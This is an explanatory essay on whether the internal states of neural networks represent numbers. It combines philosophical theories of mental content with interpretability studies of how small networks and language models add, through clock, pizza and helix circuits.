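# Can the structure of a neural network's number states fix what they represent?

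## What would it mean for a network's internal state to represent a number?

Neural networks can learn arithmetic from examples, without anyone programming in the rules. For instance, a small network can learn to add modulo 7, which means adding and then keeping only the remainder after division by 7. Given "3 + 5", it outputs 1, because 8 divided by 7 leaves 1. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute, can record everything that happens between input and output. They can identify the state that the network enters when it receives a 3 and trace how later steps use it. We might call this state the network's representation of three. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades over what makes such a description true of a brain. A network that adds is an unusually clear case, because researchers can inspect every part of it and the arithmetic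 is well understood.

The word "three" can refer to four things here. The number three is an abstract object with no location or weight, and it comes between two and four whatever anyone calls it. The numeral "3" is a mark that people use for the number, as the Romans used "III". The token is what the network receives, an entry in a fixed list of symbols. The symbol "3" could be at position 3 or position 18 in that list, and the sums would be the same. The activation is the pattern of activity that the token produces inside the network, which researchers write as a list of perhaps a hundred decimals.

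Researchers use those decimals to describe the activation, but that doesn't mean the activation represents a number. A holiday photograph is also stored as a list of numbers, and it isn't about arithmetic. The token doesn't supply the arithmetic either. If the network starts from random settings, nothing in its input indicates that 3 comes between 2 and 4. Swapping 3 and 6 throughout the training examples would leave the learning problem exactly as hard as before. Whatever order the internal states end up in must therefore come from the training sums.

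### Content, vehicle and error

Philosophers distinguish a representation's *content*, which is what it represents, from its *vehicle*, the physical or computational state that carries the content. Martínez (2025) notes in *Mental Representation* that one can talk about a vehicle without deciding what it is about, or whether it is about anything. In the example, the vehicle is an activation, and the candidate content is that the first number is three. Interpretability researchers often blur the two. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the field uses "feature" sometimes for a direction in the space of activations and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. If seven activations lie on a circle, that is a fact about vehicles, and it takes a separate argument to show that their contents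 are numbers.

A prior question is whether a state represents anything at all. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, imagines a physiologist who announces that kidneys use representations to filter blood. Even after a full explanation of the nephrons and hormones, one could still ask what the word "representation" added. The same challenge applies to a network, since we can describe its workings as multiplications and additions. Morgan takes three marks of representation from the philosopher William Ramsey (not the Ramsey discussed below). A representation is about something, it can be wrong, and its content is relevant to what it causes.

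Theories of content are judged largely by whether they allow a state to be wrong. Martínez shows this with a toy theory that nobody has held, on which a state's content is whatever caused it. A red wall causes a certain state in an observer, and so does a white wall under a hidden red bulb. The toy theory implies that the state means "red wall, or white wall in red light", so it can never be false. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Now suppose that noise makes the adding network, given "3 + 5", enter the state it normally enters for 4 and answer 2. The obvious explanation is that the network represented the 3 as a 4. The toy theory rules this out because a 3 caused the state, so the state means "4, or 3 with noise" and is accurate even though the answer is wrong. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, quotes Fred Dretske's claim that only a system able to get things wrong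 has "something approximating meaning".

Accounts of representation differ on whether a state must be able to misrepresent. Harding proposed in 2023 that a network represents a property only if a state carries information about it, the network uses that information for a task, and the state could misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the last condition, arguing that misrepresentation alone explains nothing and so does not belong in a diagnostic list. That may be reasonable for some purposes, but it seems to cause a problem for numbers, because without the possibility of error it is hard to say how a state that means three differs from one that merely tends to occur with the token "3". *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) keeps the condition and applies it to a network that compares pairs of inputs. Sometimes part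 of the network goes into its "same" state for two inputs that differ, and the final label is wrong. According to the paper, it is natural to say that this part misrepresents the inputs, and perhaps that the misrepresentation helps explain the wrong label.

But a standard of correctness needs a source, and *Use and usability* (2026) describes two. One is the task. If faces matter to an animal and face-like objects don't, a state that responds to both misrepresents the face-like objects. The other is format. If a state represents only information that a simple decoder could extract, even the best such decoder will make some mistakes, and we may count those as misrepresentations.

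### What researchers can observe and change

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current chatbots. A transformer first looks up a learned list of numbers for each token, called the token's *embedding*. Each layer then adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, so the total after any layer is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Later layers take their input from this total. "The state for three" can therefore mean either the embedding of "3" or the residual stream a few layers on, when the network may have mixed in information about the 5.

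A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of an activation's entries that researchers fit to predict some property of the input, such as which number the network was given. If the probe predicts well, the activation contains information about that property. But Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may never use this information, since an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing.

Researchers test whether a network uses a state through *causal intervention*, which means changing or replacing the state and checking whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. In a network that adds modulo 7, they might run "4 + 5", copy the state for the first number, and paste it into a run on "3 + 5". If the state does what they think, the answer should change from 1 to 2. Deleting a state is a weaker test when the answer doesn't change, because a second copy elsewhere may keep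 the answer right. A positive result can also mislead. Barez and colleagues report that, with a complicated enough translation between activations and hypothesis, researchers can match even a randomly initialised network to any algorithm they choose.

If the swap works with a simple translation, later layers treat the pasted state as they treat the state for 4. But that state could still be about the number four, the token "4", or nothing.

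### Why numbers are a hard case for causal theories

The most familiar way to close that gap for ordinary thoughts is to say that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. The causal theories philosophers have defended also restrict which causes count, for example by appealing to normal viewing conditions or biological function. A fox seen in bad light then causes a false thought of a dog rather than a true thought of a dog-or-fox.

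Numbers don't cause anything, so a causal theory has no causes to filter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* raises this difficulty for a mental version of "+", which would have to stand in a causal relation to the addition function, an abstract object. Causal theorists typically concede the point. They say that the right causal link is enough for meaning but not necessary, and leave abstract contents to some other account, perhaps one on which a term gets its meaning from its role among other terms.

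A child who counts apples may be in a kind of causal contact with threeness, since trios do cause things. The adding network receives only the token "3", never a trio. That token causes the network's state, so on a causal theory it is a good candidate for what the state is about, but it is not a number.

### Structure as the source of content

Modular arithmetic suggests a different sort of link. Picture a clock face with seven hours, marked 0 to 6. To add 5 to 3, start at 3 and go on five hours, through 4, 5, 6 and 0, to arrive at 1. The numbers 1, 8 and 15 all land on the same mark, because they share a remainder, or *residue*, after division by 7 (the *modulus*). Each residue goes with a turn of the hand:

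| Residue | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise turn from the top | 0° | 51.4° | 102.9° | 154.3° | 205.7° | 257.1° | 308.6° |

We can now add residues by combining their turns. The turns for 3 and 5 add up to 411.4°, which is a full circle plus 51.4°, the turn for 1. This works for every pair in the table. If f(a) is the turn that goes with residue a, then f(a + b) is always f(a) followed by f(b). An *isomorphism* is a mapping that pairs things off one to one and preserves every relation or operation under consideration in this way.

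A *structural correspondence* can be looser. It is any mapping under which relations among the vehicles mirror relations among other things. Seven shades of grey, darker for larger numbers, would preserve the order of 0 to 6 but have nothing that corresponds to addition. Williams (2025) notes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that the mirroring relation can also differ in kind from the one it mirrors. Williams's examples include language models whose activations for colour words are closer together when the colours are more alike, an effect that is modest but statistically significant.

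In its simplest form, the structural answer is that a state represents three because it is related to the network's other states in the same way that three is related to the other numbers. The number doesn't have to have any causal effect on the network. This answer is appealing for networks that turn their inputs into angles and add by combining rotations, as some small networks do.

The structural view also has an obvious weakness, which Egan points out: mappings are easy to construct. Suppose we pair seven coffee mugs with the seven residues, stipulate that the mug for 3 "plus" the mug for 5 is the mug for 1, and fill in the remaining sums the same way. The mugs are then isomorphic to arithmetic modulo 7, but they represent nothing. For this reason, Williams observes, theorists rarely treat a correspondence as sufficient. They generally also want the system to use it in a way that helps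 explain why the system succeeds at some task. The mugs fail that test, and a network whose later layers combine the angles might pass it. But this requirement makes representation depend partly on success at a task, when the theory was supposed to rely on structure alone.

### Success as the source of content

Another approach explains what a belief represents in terms of successful action. The idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1927 about a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. The chicken's behaviour is useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous, and for Ramsey that condition is what the chicken believes (Nanay 2012, *Success semantics*). J. T. Whyte developed the remark into a general theory in the 1990 paper "Success Semantics". On Whyte's account, a belief combines with a desire to cause an action, and the belief's truth-condition is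 whatever guarantees that the action will fulfil the desire.

A network has no desires in any obvious sense, so something else has to settle what counts as success. During training, a piece of code called the *checker* does this by comparing the output with the required answer, and it supplies the signal that adjusts the network. Whyte tied the simplest desires to whatever reinforces the behaviour they lead to, which makes replacing desires with a checker more plausible than it may sound. On the success-based account, a state then means three because acting on it succeeds when three is the right value. Suppose the state is in the first slot and a 5 is in the second, and the network answers 1. The checker accepts 1 only if the first number plus 5 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, and 3 is the only number from 0 to 6 that meets this condition.

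This assumes that the network has the 5 right. Suppose that on "3 + 5" it uses its state for 4 in both slots. Since 4 + 4 is also 8, the two mistakes cancel out, and the checker accepts the network's answer of 1. This is an instance of Simon Blackburn's objection to Whyte that no belief guarantees success by itself, because the agent's other beliefs may be false. The standard reply, as Nanay summarizes it, treats the problem as a set of simultaneous equations. The same belief combines with different beliefs in many actions, and one solves for all their contents together.

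We can test this reply on the adding network. If we read every state in the first slot as a number 2 higher than expected, and every state in the second slot as a number 2 lower, all 49 sums still come out right. The equations alone therefore don't exclude this reading, but they do if the network uses a single code for both slots. Any shift c then applies to both numbers and changes every sum by 2c. The sums stay right only if 7 divides 2c, and for c between 0 and 6 that happens only when c is 0.

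Nanay also objects that true beliefs don't guarantee success. All my beliefs about where the cookies are may be true, yet I may fail to get them because the cupboard is locked. Likewise, a network could start from two accurate states and still give a wrong answer because of a fault in a late layer. Whyte's remedy was to add a belief that nothing stands in the way, but Nanay argues that such a belief either fails to guarantee success or guarantees it by definition. Nanay would restrict the theory to states that directly guide action. Ramsey had also limited it, excluding beliefs that people consciously assert in words or other symbols. The network's state for its first number is probably closer to the chicken's state than to an assertion, even though a symbol triggers it, so the narrower theory may still cover it.

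Like the structural answer, the success-based answer doesn't require numbers to cause anything. "The first number is three" can be the condition for success even though three itself causes nothing. But the checker has no more access to numbers than the network does. It compares one token with another, and in the training examples the first number is three exactly when the first token is "3". A defender of success-based content therefore needs a reason to prefer the number to the token. The structural answer faces a similar problem. Williams warns that a match with one structure may be a by-product of a match with another, and that the other may be what really explains the system's behaviour.

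## How do small networks learn to add on a clock?

The adding network in the last section was a simplified example, but researchers have trained and analyzed many real ones. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums as the training set. For thousands of rounds of training, the network got only those sums right. Then it began to answer almost all the others correctly. Those answers were not in the training set, so the network must have learned a method for computing them.

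Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's method from its weights and activations. In outline, the network places each number on several circles, adds the angles, and scores every possible answer by how close its angle is to the total.

### Adding by rotation

On a single circle, the number a corresponds to the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. Here p is the modulus, and the *frequency* k is the whole number of times the clock hand goes round as a runs from 0 to p. With p = 7 and k = 1, we get the seven-hour clock from before, where each step is 51.4°. The network's embedding for a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), the two coordinates of the tip of the hand, rather than the angle itself.

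The next layers have to turn the coordinates for a and b into the coordinates for a + b. Two identities from school trigonometry do this:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the hand for 3 has its tip at (−0.901, 0.434) and the hand for 5 at (−0.223, −0.975). The first identity gives 0.901 × 0.223 + 0.434 × 0.975, or about 0.62. The second gives −0.434 × 0.223 + 0.901 × 0.975, or about 0.78. A hand with its tip at (0.62, 0.78) points to 51.4°, the mark for 1, so the calculation reaches the answer without computing 8 first.

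Finally, the network scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right residue and lower for the rest. This step is easy for a network, because the score expands to cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the score is just a weighted sum of the two coordinates. These are the scores for 3 + 5, first with frequency 1 and then with frequency 2, where every angle doubles:

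| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Both added | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

### Why several frequencies help

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours, 0 and 2. Adding frequency 2 widens the margin to 1.6, because 0 and 2 score low on the second circle. The wrong answers that score highest on the second circle, 4 and 5, score lowest on the first. With frequency 3 as well, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong one scores −0.5.

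The extra circles matter much more for a large modulus. On a clock with 113 hours, one step is about 3.2°. With a single frequency of 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so a tiny amount of noise could make a neighbour score higher. Nanda and colleagues' network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, 16 steps away, scores about 2.6.

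### Evidence for the circuit

The first evidence is in the embeddings. A *Fourier transform* breaks a sequence of values into waves of different frequencies. A sequence of 113 values has 56 possible frequencies, and an arbitrary code for the numbers would use all of them to some extent. In the trained embeddings, only six frequencies had an appreciable size, and later layers significantly used only the five listed above.

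Between the embeddings and the scores, the network has a layer of 512 neurons. Each takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called *ReLU*. The scores depend on these neurons almost entirely through ten weighted sums of their outputs, two per frequency. If the network uses the method above, the two sums in each pair should be proportional to cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). These functions account for between 93% and 98% of the variance in each sum. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula made of sines and cosines at one frequency also explains more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's output.

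A network could contain all these patterns without using them, so the deletion experiments are stronger evidence. Nanda and colleagues measured the effects by the *loss*, a penalty that falls as the network gives more probability to the right answers. Deleting the ten sums from the neurons' output raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 expected from guessing at random among 113 answers. Keeping only the ten sums halved the original loss. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores also did clear damage, while deleting any other frequency did none.

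The researchers fitted a sum of five cosines in a + b − c that explains 95% of the variance in the network's own scores. When they replaced the scores with this sum, the loss fell to a fifth of its former value. The drop in loss is less informative than the 95% figure, because any function of a + b − c that peaks at zero gets every sum right, however the network itself works.

### The pizza circuit

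The trigonometric identities require the network to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. A transformer can do this in its attention layer, which copies information between positions in amounts that depend on the input. If the amount depends on one number and the information on the other, the result is a product. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, removed this option by holding the attention constant, so that the network could only add the two embeddings and pass the sum to ordinary neurons. The network still learned to add perfectly modulo 59, and its embeddings still formed circles.

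*The Clock and the Pizza* calls this network's method the *pizza*, since it works inside the circle, and calls Nanda and colleagues' method the *clock*. The pizza circuit averages the two numbers' points on the circle. On the seven-hour clock, 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°, and the point midway between them lies in the direction of 205.7°. Doubling that angle gives the same total as adding the two turns, so the answer is again 1. For pairs such as 1 and 5, the midpoint falls on the opposite side of the centre from half the summed angle, but doubling corrects this because it turns the half-turn difference into a full turn. The circuit can approximate the doubling without multiplication, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values.

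The weakness of this method is that the midpoint of two nearly opposite points is close to the centre, where a small error can change its direction completely. On an ordinary twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 are exact opposites and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the centre, although their sums differ. The pizza circuit's score reflects this:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. Modulo 7 with frequency 1, the factor is 0.62 for 3 + 5 but only 0.22 for 1 + 5. Extra frequencies therefore also help because a pair with a small factor at one frequency can have a large factor at another. On the circle with frequency 2, the points for 1 and 5 are close together, and the factor is 0.90.

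Zhong and colleagues tested whether the constant-attention network's accuracy depends on a − b by cutting its embeddings down to a single circle. Accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles, it recovered to 91.4%. A network with ordinary attention showed no such dependence and reached 100% accuracy with three circles. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores. The clock formula is wrong for that network but still explained 75%, which suggests that a fairly good fit is poor evidence for one circuit over another.

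*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest explanation of how neurons that don't multiply can produce a function of a + b. It studies a small network without attention that adds modulo 23. Each neuron receives the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. Squaring this sum would produce a product of the two waves, since (A + B)² = A² + 2AB + B². ReLU has a component that, like squaring, gives the same output for an input and its negative. When the researchers replaced ReLU with squaring in the trained network, accuracy stayed at 100%. When they replaced it with cubing, which has no such component, accuracy fell to about 4%, roughly what guessing among 23 answers would give.

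The terms other than the product are mostly noise. They depend on where each neuron's wave starts, its *phase*, so they largely cancel when many neurons have evenly spread phases. The effect of a − b doesn't cancel. He and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of the network, this effect leaves two false peaks, at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the true one. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the false peaks would be at 6 and 3.

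### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which is about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose we want a number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition limits us to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Mathematicians call each list a *coset*.

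This works because 91 is 7 × 13. The moduli 113 and 59 are prime, so they can't be factored to get such clues. McCracken and colleagues propose that each frequency gives a rougher clue instead. On the circle for frequency k, the numbers next to c are c − d and c + d, where d is the number for which k × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the modulus. These are usually not c − 1 and c + 1. An *approximate coset* is a run of such steps on either side of c.

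The table for 3 + 5 contains two of these. Frequency 1 has a step of 1 and gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2. Frequency 2 has a step of 4, because 2 × 4 = 8, which is 1 modulo 7, and it gives positive scores to 4, 1 and 5. The only number in both sets is 1. The network adds scores, whereas the theorem would intersect lists of candidates, but the effect is similar.

McCracken and colleagues prove that a first-layer neuron that responds to a wave in a plus a wave in b is active only on an approximate coset. They also prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows no faster than the logarithm of the modulus. By their bound, six randomly chosen frequencies have at least an even chance, for modulus 113, of separating the right answer from every wrong one by a fifth of the maximum score. Squaring the modulus to 12,769 raises the number of frequencies needed only to eleven.

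To test this, McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and attention-free networks with one to four layers, on both prime and composite moduli. The number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically. In the attention-free networks, they could replace the neurons in every layer with idealised waves and keep perfect accuracy. In the transformers, these simple waves were enough only in the first layer, and later layers also needed terms in a + b. With modulus 66, which is composite, networks favoured the frequencies that give exact cosets. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings don't fit the logarithmic pattern. They learn every available frequency, a number equal to about half the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

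I think the unification is right, but it covers less than the word "universal" suggests. The abstract algorithm requires each frequency to narrow down the answer and the combined scores to pick out a single candidate. It doesn't specify how a frequency combines a with b, which is where the clock and the pizza differ, so networks could share the abstract algorithm and still have different circuits.

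### The shape of the first layer

Much the same team later questioned the finer distinction too. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained 703 networks of each of four designs to add modulo 59. Two designs were Zhong and colleagues' transformers, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention. The other two had no attention; one added the two embeddings, and the other placed them side by side. In each network, the team grouped the first-layer neurons that shared a frequency and recorded the inputs to each group for all 3,481 pairs of numbers. A group's inputs for each pair give one point, and the points together form a shape.

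Each candidate circuit would arrange the points in a different shape. If the network had already combined the two rotations, only a + b would matter and the points would form a circle. If it had averaged the embeddings, as in the pizza circuit, they would fill a disc. If it had kept a and b separate, they would form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one direction around it for each number. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that, when the neurons respond to simple waves, the points can't form a circle and their shape depends on the phases. A group of neurons gives a disc if each neuron has the same phase for a as for b, and a torus if the two phases are unrelated.

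The networks that placed the embeddings side by side had a torus. The other three designs mostly had a disc, including the transformers with ordinary attention, which were supposed to be clocks. A trained clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published also had a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure clock "does not occur naturally in practice". In all four designs, later steps turn the first shape into a ring or circle, and the position around it corresponds to a + b.

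The two kinds of transformer still differ. With ordinary attention, some first-layer neurons carry a term in a + b alongside their simple waves. The two kinds also differ clearly, on average, in one of Zhong and colleagues' measures, which compares how sensitive the scores are to the embedding of a and to the embedding of b. The result is consistent with the experiments on the network that added modulo 113, because the ten sums in those experiments come after the neurons have applied ReLU, where we should expect to find a function of a + b. The clock describes the computation from input to output better than it describes what enters the first layer of neurons.

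### How general is the result?

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) tested whether the circuit depends on how a network learns. They used more than ten learning rules to train attention-free networks to add modulo 31. Every rule that got a network to generalise led to the same sort of Fourier computation, although the number of neurons varied widely. With the standard rule, keeping only the six strongest of 15 frequencies left the network 86% accurate, compared with 40% when keeping six random ones. Removing the six strongest left it 19% accurate, compared with 62% when removing six random ones.

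By Zhong and colleagues' measures, none of these networks used the pizza algorithm. This fits the work on shapes, because Sager and colleagues fed in the two numbers side by side. But the formula fits their networks less closely than it fits the one that adds modulo 113. Cosines in a + b − c explain 57% of the variance in the scores under the standard rule, and between 42% and 90% under the others. The algorithm therefore leaves a good deal of these networks' output unexplained, though the unexplained part rarely changes the answer.

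*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) calls sparse Fourier codes a universal property of networks that have learned modular addition. For modulus 97, it found that five frequencies held 98.5% of the energy in a transformer's embeddings and about 75% in two attention-free networks. These figures come from one training run for each type of network, which is weak evidence for a universal claim. Zhong and colleagues had earlier found circular embeddings in only 34% of their one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy on unseen sums. For transformers with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Their criterion for a circle was strict, so some of the rest may have been nearly circular, but others had embeddings along a line or a more tangled curve. Zhong and colleagues left the workings of those networks for later study.

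Replacement experiments support the same conclusion as the deletion experiments, at least for small transformers. *Where Grokking Happens* (2026) used them among other tests and found that selected frequencies affect the answer mainly through the final layer of neurons. It warns against assuming that this holds for all architectures. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a related circuit for modular multiplication.

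The residues and the turns of a hand are both *groups*, sets with an operation that combines any two members and can always be undone. With a prime modulus, each of these frequencies gives an isomorphism between the residues and a set of turns. The coffee mugs in the last section had an isomorphism too, but nothing used it. In the networks with circular codes, the later layers extract the sum from the circles, and damaging the circles ruins the answers. The evidence comes from networks with at most a few layers, trained from scratch on a single operation, with a separate token for every number.

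## What number structure has been found inside language models?

A language model learns to predict text, which contains few sums. Unlike the sums learned by the small networks in the last section, these don't wrap around, so 60 + 70 is 130 rather than a remainder. Researchers have found that language models put numbers on both lines and circles, although one might expect only a line for ordinary addition. Much of the recent work tries to determine which shapes the models use when they add.

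### The generalized helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models with six to eight billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. All three models represent each number in these sums as a single token, so 37 isn't split into a 3 and a 7.

The researchers recorded GPT-J's activations for 360 consecutive numbers and applied a Fourier transform. Among the shorter waves, those with periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. A wave's *period* is the distance along the number line after which it repeats, so a wave of period 10 has the same value at 7, 17 and 27. For numbers up to 99, the activations also moved steadily in one direction as the number grew. A circle combined with a steady movement is a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. Kantamneni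 and Tegmark's *generalized helix* has several circles that share one straight-line component:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The brackets hold nine quantities that depend on the number a. C is a table of weights, which linear regression chooses so that the result comes as close as possible to the model's real activation, a list of 4,096 decimals. These are the positions of three numbers on the helix:

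| Number | Line | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 37 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 133.2° |
| 38 | 38 | 0° | 216° | 288° | 136.8° |
| 47 | 47 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 169.2° |

The numbers 37 and 47 are at the same point on every circle except the one with period 100. On that circle, 37 and 38 are almost at the same point, but they are clearly apart on the other circles. Angles add as they did on the seven-hour clock, so on the circle with period 10, the angles for 37 and 38 add up to the angle for 75.

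The researchers used some judgement in choosing the periods. The peak at period 2 disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360, and they chose a period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

### Testing the helix by replacing activations

Regression returns the best-fitting helix whether or not the model uses one. To find out whether GPT-J does, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on sums such as 12 + 25, replaced its state for 12 with the fitted helix's point for 37, and measured how far the score for 62 rose. For comparison, they also pasted in the model's real state for 37, a polynomial approximation, and an approximation from *principal component analysis*. This last method is a plain statistical fit, which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most and assumes nothing about numbers. Each approximation had nine dimensions. The table gives the largest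 rise in score at any layer, for addition and five other tasks:

| Task | Real state | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

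For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real state, and the principal components had 73%. The circles without the line had 82%, so the line contributed little here. Deleting the helix's directions damaged addition about as much as deleting the whole state.

As a control, the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers and fitted a new helix. Pasting in points from this helix did not restore the answers. The coffee mugs would match arithmetic equally well in any order, but a nine-part formula can't fit just any order, so its success with the real one is a substantive fact about GPT-J's activations. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked for the other 20%.

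The helix did worse than the principal components at division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation x − a = 0. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that number states may have further structure that the helix misses. The equation is interesting, despite the small gap, because the model only has to repeat a, which it could do by tracking which token it received, without using anything that corresponds to the number's size or remainders.

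### From two numbers to an answer

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J, which has 28 layers, adds in four steps:

1. It turns a and b into points on the helix, each at its own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy these points to the last token, the equals sign. An attention head is one of the 16 parts of an attention layer.
3. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine the two points into the helix point for a + b.
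4. Neurons in layers 19 to 27, along with a few more heads, turn that point into scores for the possible answers.

Interventions support much of this outline. Restoring 20 of the model's 448 attention heads has 84% of the effect of restoring all of them, and 11 of the 20 mainly carry a and b. At some layers, the nine-part helix for a + b approximates the last token's state better than 27 principal components do. The model still completed 80% of the prompts when the researchers held all but about 1% of the neurons at their average values.

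Step 3 is the least certain. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole method the clock and suggest that the neurons use the trigonometric identities from the last section, but they could not isolate this calculation. A pizza circuit would also end with a + b on a circle, so finding the sum there doesn't show how the model computed it. The evidence is weakest for Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, because the helix for a + b explains less of its behaviour. Kantamneni and Tegmark think it may also use other methods. On a rival account, all these models do arithmetic using many neurons that each apply a simple heuristic.

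### Waves or digits?

Language models had shown similar waves before. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2-XL, an older model, extra training on sums until it reached 99.7% accuracy. Its embeddings contained strong waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. When the team filtered long waves out of the output of the neuron layers, accuracy fell to 36%, and answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually had the right units digit. When they filtered short waves out of the output of the attention layers, accuracy fell to 78%, and the errors were smaller than 6. The long waves seem to give the answer's approximate size, while the short ones distinguish it from nearby numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, where such waves come from depends on how the tokenizer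 splits numbers.

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) describes number states in terms of digits instead. Levy and Geva trained a separate probe for each digit in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, representing the ten possible values as ten positions on a circle. On unseen numbers, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. In most other bases, accuracy was below 20%. A single circle for the whole number worked less than 1% of the time, which isn't surprising, since its 2,000 positions are only 0.18° apart.

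Llama's mistakes also seem to be about digits. When Levy and Geva asked it for the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, it was wrong 8% of the time when the hundreds digit differed and 6% when the units digit differed. If the model simply compared positions on a line, it should detect differences of hundreds much more easily than differences of units.

But a probe can also recover the digits from the helix. The helix's circle with period 10 gives the units digit. On the circle with period 100, each tens digit covers an arc of 36°, so a probe can rotate the circle by about 16° and round to the nearest of ten positions. Without noise, this gives the right tens digit for every number from 0 to 99, even though 39 is as close to 40 as to 38 on that circle. So the probes' success doesn't show that the model breaks numbers into digits.

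Levy and Geva therefore moved Llama's state for a number halfway around one digit's circle, which should turn 375 into 325, and asked the model to add 0. It gave the intended number exactly in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and a close number in about half. A random guess would be right 0.1% of the time, so the model does use these directions, but it probably has other information about the number too. Changing the tens digit by 5 is also a half-turn on the helix's circle with period 100, so the result for that digit doesn't favour digits over the helix. Baeumel and colleagues provide more direct evidence for digits. According to *Close enough?* (2026), they found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that have a single token for a three-digit number.

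### A circle that the model doesn't add with

Llama3.1-8B also arranges the months in a circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that the model computes the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by going halfway around the circle.

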